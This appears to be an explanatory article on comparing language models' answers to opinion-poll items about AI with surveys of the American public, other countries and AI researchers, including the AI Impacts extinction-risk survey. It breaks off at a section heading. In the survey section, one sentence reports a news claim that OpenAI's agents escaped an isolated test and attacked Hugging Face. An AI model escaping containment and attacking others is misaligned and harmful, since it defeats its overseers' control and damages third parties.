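# Comparing Language Models' Attitudes Toward AI With Surveys of the Public and AI Experts

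## What it means to put an opinion poll to a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text, so a researcher can give one a question from an opinion poll and record which option it picks. Researchers have done this with questions on politics, religion and personal relationships, and have compared the models' answers with those of the people who took the original polls. Only a few studies have used questions about artificial intelligence itself, and much of the method comes from work on other subjects.

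One question about AI will serve as the example. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has put it to U.S. adults every year since 2021. After the words "Overall, would you say", it continues: "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" The respondent finishes the sentence with one of three options: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew rotates the order of the first two and always keeps "equally" last. People who skip the question online, or who refuse or say they don't know on the telephone, go down as "no answer". (In 2021 the question opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, so any comparison with that year crosses a change of wording.)

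An *item* is a survey question with fixed wording and options. Its *answer distribution* is the share of answers each option receives. In June 2026, the distribution for this item was 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, 9% more excited and 1% no answer.

A model given the same item will often pick an option too, but its situation has little else in common with a human respondent's. The phrase "makes you feel" is meant for people whose daily lives AI is entering. A retired nurse can think of her clinic's new booking system or her grandson's homework. The model has no such daily life to draw on, and on one reading it is the thing the question is about. Pew also wanted the nurse's answer only as a small part of an estimate of what the whole country thinks, and a model's answer is not part of any such estimate.

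### What a poll estimates

A poll questions a small group of people, the sample, to learn about the larger population they belong to. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), the population for the June survey was everyone aged 18 or over living in the United States outside institutions. Pew surveys these people through a standing panel. To recruit members, it draws home addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to the households, and selects the adult with the next birthday in each. Nobody can volunteer, and Pew can estimate how likely each member was to end up on the panel.

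Pew sampled 4,069 panel members in June, and 3,488 (86%) answered. That rate covers only people who were already on the panel. Most households never responded to the recruitment survey, and other people declined to join the panel or dropped out later. The response rate is 3% when Pew counts all of these losses.

People who take part may differ from people who don't, so Pew weights the answers. If young men made up 10% of the population but only 5% of the respondents, each young man's answer would count double. The weights make the sample match the country on age, education, race, party, religion, frequency of internet use and several other traits, and the published 52% is a weighted share. If panel members feel differently about AI from people of the same age, education and party who didn't respond to the invitation, weighting won't remove the resulting error.

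The margin of sampling error for the full sample is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If Pew drew many samples in the same way, an interval of that width around each result would contain the true figure about 19 times in 20. The textbook formula for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 1.7 points for p = 0.5 and n = 3,488, and the unequal weights raise it slightly. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 2.8 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican. These margins cover only the chance variation from sampling, and Pew warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add other errors.

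When a researcher compares a model with this survey, U.S. adults in June 2026 are the *reference population* and their answer distribution is the *baseline*. The date is part of the definition because public opinion can change. In December 2022, 38% of respondents to the same item said they were more concerned than excited, and a model that looked close to the public then could look far from it now without having changed.

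### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes them on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result, called a *base model*, can continue either an enthusiast's essay about AI or an alarmed one, since its training text contains both.

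In post-training, the developer uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model again, so that preferred replies become more likely and unwanted ones less likely. Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant, the character that ordinary users talk to, as one of many that the model has learned to write. Companies hire annotators to mark replies as good or bad during post-training, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) points out that the opinions of the annotators and the companies can enter the model.

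A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a researcher labels Pew's options A, B and C, and a model assigns 5% to A (more excited), 25% to B (more concerned) and 70% to C (equally excited and concerned). Under common settings, the software picks a token at random, roughly in line with those probabilities, so the same question can produce C one time and B the next. Other settings always pick the most likely token, so the answer is C every time. To get a distribution of answers, a researcher can read the probabilities directly, if the developer exposes them, or ask the question many times and count the answers.

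That imaginary 5/25/70 and Pew's 9/52/37 measure different things. Pew's split reflects disagreement between people, most of whom would presumably give the same answer if Pew asked again an hour later, whereas the model's shows how much a single system's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. A model that matched Pew perfectly would be an odd product, because it would randomly tell about half of its users that it was more concerned than excited and roughly one in eleven the opposite.

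In practice, a model's answers often vary far less than a population's. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example about climate change rather than AI. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered a question about their level of concern 100 times, with a role prompt written for each model. All 900 answers fell into the "high concern" category, which 49% of the human respondents had chosen. This sample is closer to nine respondents asked 100 times each than to 900 respondents. Further runs would measure each model's response to that prompt more precisely, but would not add respondents. A margin of error computed from these runs would therefore not apply to any population.

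### Three different requests

"Asking a model a poll question" can mean at least three things. With the Pew item they look like this:

| Task | What the researcher asks | What the answer should be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | The item alone, with no identity assigned | Whichever reference population the researcher has chosen, such as all U.S. adults |
| Persona answer | The item, with an instruction to answer as, say, a 24-year-old American | Real people who fit the description |
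| Prediction | What share of U.S. adults chose each option in June 2026? | The published result |

Suppose a model's *default answer* is "equally concerned and excited", which it picks in every run. Only 37% of adults chose that option, so the *gap* (the difference between the model's answers and the baseline, whatever its cause) is large. The item asks how "you" feel and has no correct answer, so the gap doesn't mean the model made a mistake. It describes what a user who asked the same question would probably get.

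A *persona answer*, unlike a default answer, can misrepresent the people the model was asked to imitate. Bisbee et al., in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt demographic and political profiles and then answer questions about its feelings toward social and political groups. Researchers sometimes call collections of such answers "silicon samples". They are meant to reproduce what similar people would say, so the answers of a model playing a 24-year-old American should be compared with those of young adults, not the whole country. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026 and 11% were more excited. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 59% and 4%. A model that played the 24-year-old as an enthusiast half the time would therefore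 misrepresent young Americans, but that error would reveal little about the answer the same model gives without a persona. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a public demonstration that puts ethical and political questions to 20 models, shows that a model's answer to the same question can change with the role.

In *prediction*, the model answers a factual question about other people. If it put the share answering "more concerned" at 38%, it would be wrong by 14 points. That figure was correct in December 2022, so the obvious explanation would be out-of-date training text. Such an error would not be evidence that the model leans for or against AI.

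Actual prompts do not always separate role-play from prediction. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is "simulating a survey respondent" and, two sentences later, that its task is to "predict how this person would answer". The model could follow these instructions either by answering in character or by forecasting the person's answer as an outside observer.

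Studies disagree about how well language models simulate public opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this disagreement comes from confusing two tasks, generating individual answers and estimating how the public's answers are distributed. The best evidence for this comes from surveys that are not specifically about AI. The researchers tested six matched base and post-trained models on Pew's panel. Base models were better at generating individual answers that together approximate the public's distribution, while post-trained models were generally better at stating the distribution when asked for it directly. A researcher could therefore reverse the models' ranking by changing the request.

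In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a similar split within individual models. They asked three models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, as a typical member of a given country. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options, and separately had it write out the percentage of people in that country who would choose each option. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the questions, averaged over the three models. The written percentages were closer to the distribution of human opinion, while the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. Similarly, a model might state the 52% in the Pew item correctly and still choose "equally" whenever it answers for itself.

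Even when a model is asked a question without being assigned an identity, it may predict how people would answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, with no assigned identity, how probable it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He thinks their answers likely reflect the training data, including published polls of experts. Pew's results are also on the web, so a model might pick "more concerned than excited" largely because its training text includes reports that most Americans do, and researchers could not tell this from the answer alone.

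### Why people make the comparison

The most practical reason to poll language models is that so many people consult them. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). People use chatbots mainly to search for information, and some of those searches will concern AI itself, such as whether it will take the user's job or whether governments should restrain it. If a popular model's replies in these conversations resemble its answers to polls, a slant in its poll answers would recur across many conversations. That resemblance needs to be tested separately.

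Unlike abortion or gun control, AI is also a subject that touches the developers' own interests. They sell AI, and public alarm can drive away customers or bring regulation. It isn't clear which way this should push a model's answers, since leaders of some of these companies have themselves warned of AI's dangers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), whose comparison of models with Pew's respondents became a pattern for later work, mentions in passing that Anthropic's models had produced the claim that AI was no existential threat to humanity. A difference between a model's answers and the public's cannot show whether such a claim came from the training text or from the company's preferences, and it does not by itself amount to bias.

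Other people make the comparison because they hope to replace respondents with models, which would be much cheaper. Pew Research Center refuses to do this. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, have more trouble with Republican views than with Democratic ones, and understate how much the public disagrees. These are serious objections to using persona answers or predictions in place of a poll, but they don't apply to someone who only wants to know what a model tells people by default.

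### What "attitude" means for a model

Here, a model's "attitude" is its pattern of answers, meaning which options it chooses, and how often, for stated items under stated instructions. For example, "the model is more concerned about AI than the public" means that the model chose "more concerned than excited" more often than the public did. The statement does not imply that the model holds a belief or feels anything, and the comparison does not require deciding whether a model has opinions.

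Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not view models as having opinions of their own, but as reflecting those of the humans involved in designing them. Kauk likewise writes that "model outputs are not beliefs". *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains the distinction in terms of measurement. A test of anxiety is valid only if anxiety exists in the subject and produces the scores. Psychologists can reasonably assume this of people, but they cannot simply assume it of a statistical model.

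Consistent answers do not solve the problem. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models' answers to established questionnaires cluster neatly by the trait each item was written to measure, but that the clusters disappear when researchers instead examine the probabilities the models assign to generated text. It suggests this happens because a model can infer from the wording what an item measures and answer to fit, with no stable disposition behind the answers. The purpose of Pew's item is also obvious from its wording, so a model could answer it in the same way.

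There is a case for speaking of a model's beliefs. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the underlying network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers discuss the beliefs of a character in a story. CivAI writes freely of what models "believe". The working definition leaves open whether the Assistant has beliefs. If it picks "equally concerned and excited" in 98 runs out of 100, that is a fact about its answers either way.

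## What the public and AI experts say about AI

Pew's question about excitement and concern gives a baseline for one population on one topic. A model's answers can be close to the public's on that question and far from them on another, and AI researchers answer many of the same questions very differently from other adults. Anyone who calls a model optimistic about AI therefore has to specify which group it is more optimistic than, and on which question.

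### Americans in 2026

In 2021, 37% of U.S. adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was still only 38% in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it had reached 51% by August 2024 and has changed little since. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports 50% for June 2025, with 10% more excited and 38% equally concerned and excited. The June 2026 figures (52%, 9% and 37%) are close enough that sampling variation could explain the differences.

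Pew Research Center found that most of the rise in concern among adults aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Concern among adults under 30 kept rising and passed 50% for the first time in 2026.

In the same June survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, about 10% expected little difference, and 14% were not sure. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

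Pew Research Center had asked a broader set of questions between 17 and 23 February, in the survey that also measured chatbot use. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% wanted it faster.

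In the same report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. (Each group includes independents who lean toward the party.) The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the current administration as much as the government's ability to regulate AI. A model trained mostly on text from before the change of president could match the national figure fairly well and still wrongly show Republicans as less confident than Democrats.

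Gallup, another polling organisation, runs an annual survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, 9% believe it does more good than harm, and 52% see equal amounts of each. Among adults aged 18 to 29, 47% see more harm, up from 36% a year earlier. Gallup also found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years. That is eight points above Pew's result, even though Pew asked about the next 20 years. The surveys also differed in that Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and the two organisations drew different samples.

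The trends in the Gallup and Pew surveys also differ. Gallup's "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. On its own, the 2025 result would have suggested that Americans were warming to AI, but Pew's measure of concern was about half in both 2024 and 2025.

The most recent of these polls is a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. Respondents preferred to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

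SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech news site, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test in July and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Pew's figures don't reflect any reaction to these events because it interviewed people in June. CBS began interviewing on 16 September, but it asked different questions from Pew, so comparing the two polls can't show whether the events changed people's minds.

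### How wording moves the result

Polls taken in the same year can seem to contradict each other about American opinion. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, compares Pew's 2025 result with one from the polling company Ipsos, which found that 42% agreed and 41% disagreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports an even split on a Gallup question. 49% chose a description of AI as "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for their benefit, and 49% chose a description of it as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society.

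| Poll of U.S. adults | What people judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them excited or concerned | 10% | 50% | 38% equally |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Which of two opposed descriptions of AI they accept | 49% | 49% | 2% |
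| Pew, February 2026 | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 31% equal, 13% not sure |
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% equal |

The favourable share is 16% or lower in the three polls that offered an "equal" answer, and above 40% in the two that asked people to judge a ready-made statement. The middle option could explain much of this difference. Suppose nearly everyone in Pew's middle group would say, if pressed, that AI products do slightly more good than harm. Together with the 10% who were excited, they would make up nearly 48% of respondents, close to the 50% who were concerned. The same population could therefore have produced both the Pew and Ipsos results.

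The questions also differ in substance, since Pew asks about a feeling and Ipsos asks about the balance of benefits and drawbacks. An accountant who saves an hour a day with a chatbot but fears for her job could truthfully give the "pro-AI" answer to Ipsos and the "anti-AI" answer to Pew. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which encourages people to think of things they can buy and use. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which would also raise the Ipsos figure. Each of Gallup's two descriptions combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it will do harm, so someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will be wonderful has no option to choose.

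On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 U.S. adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots and similar tools; others mentioned search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The larger division was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society. In the first group, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

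This is suggestive, but it calls for some caution. Second Raven is promoting the interview method it used, and it asked people for their reasons after they had answered, so some may have come up with reasons to fit their answers. People who already dislike AI may also be more willing to talk about society. Second Raven calls its overall result familiar, but 50% of its respondents agreed and only 20% disagreed, while 42% agreed and 41% disagreed with the same sentence in Ipsos's survey. The two surveys used different samples and perhaps different answer options.

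Pew has independent evidence that people mean different things by "AI." When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults what technology first came to mind when they heard the term, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

When researchers compare a model with survey respondents, the exact survey item matters as much as the population. A model that agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks would agree with a large share of Ipsos's respondents. If a researcher recorded that answer as "favourable to AI" and compared it with Pew's 10%, the model would look like an extreme enthusiast.

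### Pew's AI experts

In 2024 Pew asked the public and people who work on AI many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 adults from Pew's panel, surveyed from 12 to 18 August, with those of 1,013 experts, surveyed from 14 August to 31 October.

There is no register of AI experts to sample at random, so Pew listed people who had presented or published work at any of 21 conferences on AI in 2023 and 2024. It chose conferences on business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Pew used public information and an email-finding service to identify people in the United States and get their email addresses. Respondents then had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI.

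Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the age, sex or employers of American AI experts. McClain and colleagues say the percentages represent only the experts who replied. A margin of sampling error like the one for Pew's public surveys would have no clear meaning for them.

| Answer in the 2024 surveys | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the U.S. over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
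| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The two groups disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but much less about whether regulation will go far enough. In both groups, more people worried that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far, and the shares were similar. Although experts were generally more optimistic, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. A model whose answers were optimistic about AI and favored stricter rules would resemble Pew's experts on both points, but the public only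 on regulation.

The experts' views also differed by gender and employer. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, the gap was 10 points (22% of men and 12% of women). Male experts were also more likely than female experts to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% to 30%). Sixty per cent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

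With splits this large, the overall figure depends on the make-up of the sample. The 56% is consistent with a sample that was about three-quarters men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same answers would have produced about 50%. That is still roughly three times the public's 17%, so the sex ratio cannot explain the contrast with the public. It could matter more when comparing experts with a model whose answers are only a few points from the "expert view".

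### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading venues for technical AI research, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. Unlike Pew, AI Impacts surveyed researchers around the world and asked mainly for forecasts.

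The 2024 wave went out in December of that year, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

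One set of questions concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, respondents in 2024 gave a date of 2098. The researchers do not know why the two 2024 dates are 56 years apart, given that machines that outdo people at every task could presumably do every job. As with the public, changing the question moved the result much more than a year or two of news did.

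The question that produced the headlines asks respondents to type in the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the 2024 wave, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority of respondents give very large numbers.

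The doubling of the median may reflect only a modest change in answers. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one popular answer to the next. Across all versions of the question in the 2024 wave, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would probably have fallen below 10% again. The mean rose by only about two points.

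The choice of respondents can affect the results far more than the year of the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. This result is weak evidence about AI researchers, because the respondents had chosen to attend and their version of the question added a qualification and offered ranges of probability as answers. It does show how much a self-selected group's answers can differ from those of researchers.

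### The dispute over the extinction question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions, and he doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risk.

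Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted answering the survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

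Grace answered many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her most detailed replies address the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents to give people with no special interest a reason to answer. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. Grace also calculated that the median would still have been 5% even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the relevant question.

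Her strongest check uses respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

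These checks make it unlikely that a small group of very worried researchers produced the 5% median. The checks are less conclusive about the 85% of invited researchers who never responded in 2023, because the team could look up their demographic details but not their opinions. The 95% completion rate also excludes people who, like Dietterich, left before answering anything. Grace estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions did this. The survey could also understate researchers' concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

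Dietterich's objection is mainly about framing, so a high response rate would not answer it. Part of it does not apply to the question that produced the headlines, which mentions "future AI advances" without assuming that machines will surpass people at everything. AI Impacts also asked half the respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation before it mentioned extinction, and it tested three versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Because all three asked for the probability of a similar catastrophe, these results show that small changes in wording made little difference, but not what researchers would have said if nobody had raised extinction.

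The check on people who had given the matter little thought is also less reassuring here than it is on participation. People without a settled view are the most likely to take a cue from the question, and someone who has never considered the matter may type 5% to mean "unlikely". Grace argues that the numbers refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried, and they do support that conclusion. She does not present them as reliable forecasts.

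### Asking researchers what worries them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers around the world. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers on arXiv, an online research repository, and analysed 4,260 replies. The researchers gave lists of possible benefits and harms, and also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which people answered in their own words.

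Only 3% named existential risk, meaning that AI could cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters.

The 3% does not contradict a median of 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about faked videos, which she sees every week. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) as a separate category, at 4%, and human disempowerment as another, at 1%. AI Impacts, by contrast, puts severe disempowerment and extinction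 in the same question. Some replies fell into more than one category, so these shares cannot simply be added.

Like Pew's experts, O'Donovan's respondents were positive about AI overall. Eighty-seven per cent thought its benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. But the researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

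O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people they contacted. They offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Grace emphasises these weaknesses in her *FAQ*, with some justification, though the response rate for the AI Impacts survey had also fallen to 10% by the 2024 wave.

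A smaller survey shows how much recruitment can affect a comparison between experts and the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public in 2025. They recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey responses. Among the public, 83% considered AI's present effect on society negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For its future effect, the figures were 77% and 51%.

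As in Pew's surveys, the public was more negative than the experts, but the levels of negativity were very different. In February 2026, only 40% of Pew's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and in 2024 most of its experts expected a positive effect on the country. Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale with labels only at the ends, which may account for some of the difference. Their sample was also mostly European, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. They criticise Pew for relying on a survey panel, but Pew selected its panel members at random, whereas Loakman and Lin's respondents volunteered. Their percentages are therefore a poor baseline for any wider population.

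Even the direction of the difference between experts and the public can depend on the survey. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent. O’Donovan and colleagues asked a similar question and found that 47% of academic researchers wanted companies to obtain explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, about 49% of each group wanted explicit permission.

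## Choosing which people to compare a model with

Suppose a model answers 40% of the time that AI will have a positive effect on the United States. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 17% of the public and 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect. The model's figure is 23 points above the public's and 16 points below the experts', so critics could use the same answers to accuse it of promoting AI or of disparaging it, depending on which group they chose for comparison.

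The two gaps always differ by 39 points, the distance between the two baselines. They have opposite signs for any model whose share falls between 17% and 56%. The choice of group hardly matters where the two nearly agree, as they do on regulation. McClain and colleagues found that similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over AI. If the model chose that answer 40% of the time, it would be 17 points below the experts and 15 below the public.

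A researcher who chooses the comparison population after seeing the model's answers can choose one that produces a particular finding. It is safer to name the population beforehand and explain the choice. If another plausible population answers very differently, the researcher should report that gap too.

### One country's public

Researchers usually compare a model with a national public, because polling organisations can sample it at random and repeat the same questions for years, and because its members vote for the people who will write the laws on AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, gave another reason in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She said that most debate about AI takes place among insiders, and that polls bring in people who don't spend their days thinking about it.

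The drawback is that some of these people have no settled view. In 2024, a third of U.S. adults told Pew they were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. Yam compared them to undecided voters, whose answers may change with the news.

The researcher also has to decide which country's public to use. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report answers to Pew's question about excitement and concern from the United States and 24 other countries. These are some of the results:

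| Country, spring 2025 | How Pew interviewed people | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (June) | Online or telephone, standing panel | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | Telephone | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | Telephone | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | Face to face | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
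| India | Face to face | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | Telephone | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

If a model chose "more concerned" in 30% of its answers, its figure would be low compared with Americans' and high compared with South Koreans'. The last column, which is the remainder of 100%, also affects comparisons. Nigeria is five points below Germany on concern, but a fifth of Nigerians gave no answer. Among people who did answer, the figure is about 30% in both countries. A model that always picks an option should probably be compared only with people who answered, though leaving out people without an opinion also changes the population.

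All the samples were nationally representative, but Pew surveyed people by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through standing panels in Australia and the United States. People may answer differently in person than on a web form. Pew mostly used face-to-face interviews in countries where fewer people had heard much about AI, so these results can't show how much the survey method contributed to differences between countries.

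Pew Research Center repeated the question in 37 countries in 2026 (*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). A median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The 2025 median was 34%, but it came from a smaller set of countries, so the difference doesn't measure a change in opinion.

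A researcher can't label a country "pro-AI" and use it as an optimistic baseline for every item. South Koreans, for example, are much less concerned about AI overall than Americans but slightly more pessimistic about jobs. In 2026, 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited and 21% were mainly excited, so at most 18% were mainly concerned. Yet 76% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to the Hungarian news site 444.hu's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026). The American figure was 71%.

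A national figure can also hide differences within a country that are larger than those between countries. In the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of Greeks under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. Many older people in such countries rarely use the internet and may never use a chatbot, which is a reason to question whether their answers belong in the baseline.

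### The world's public

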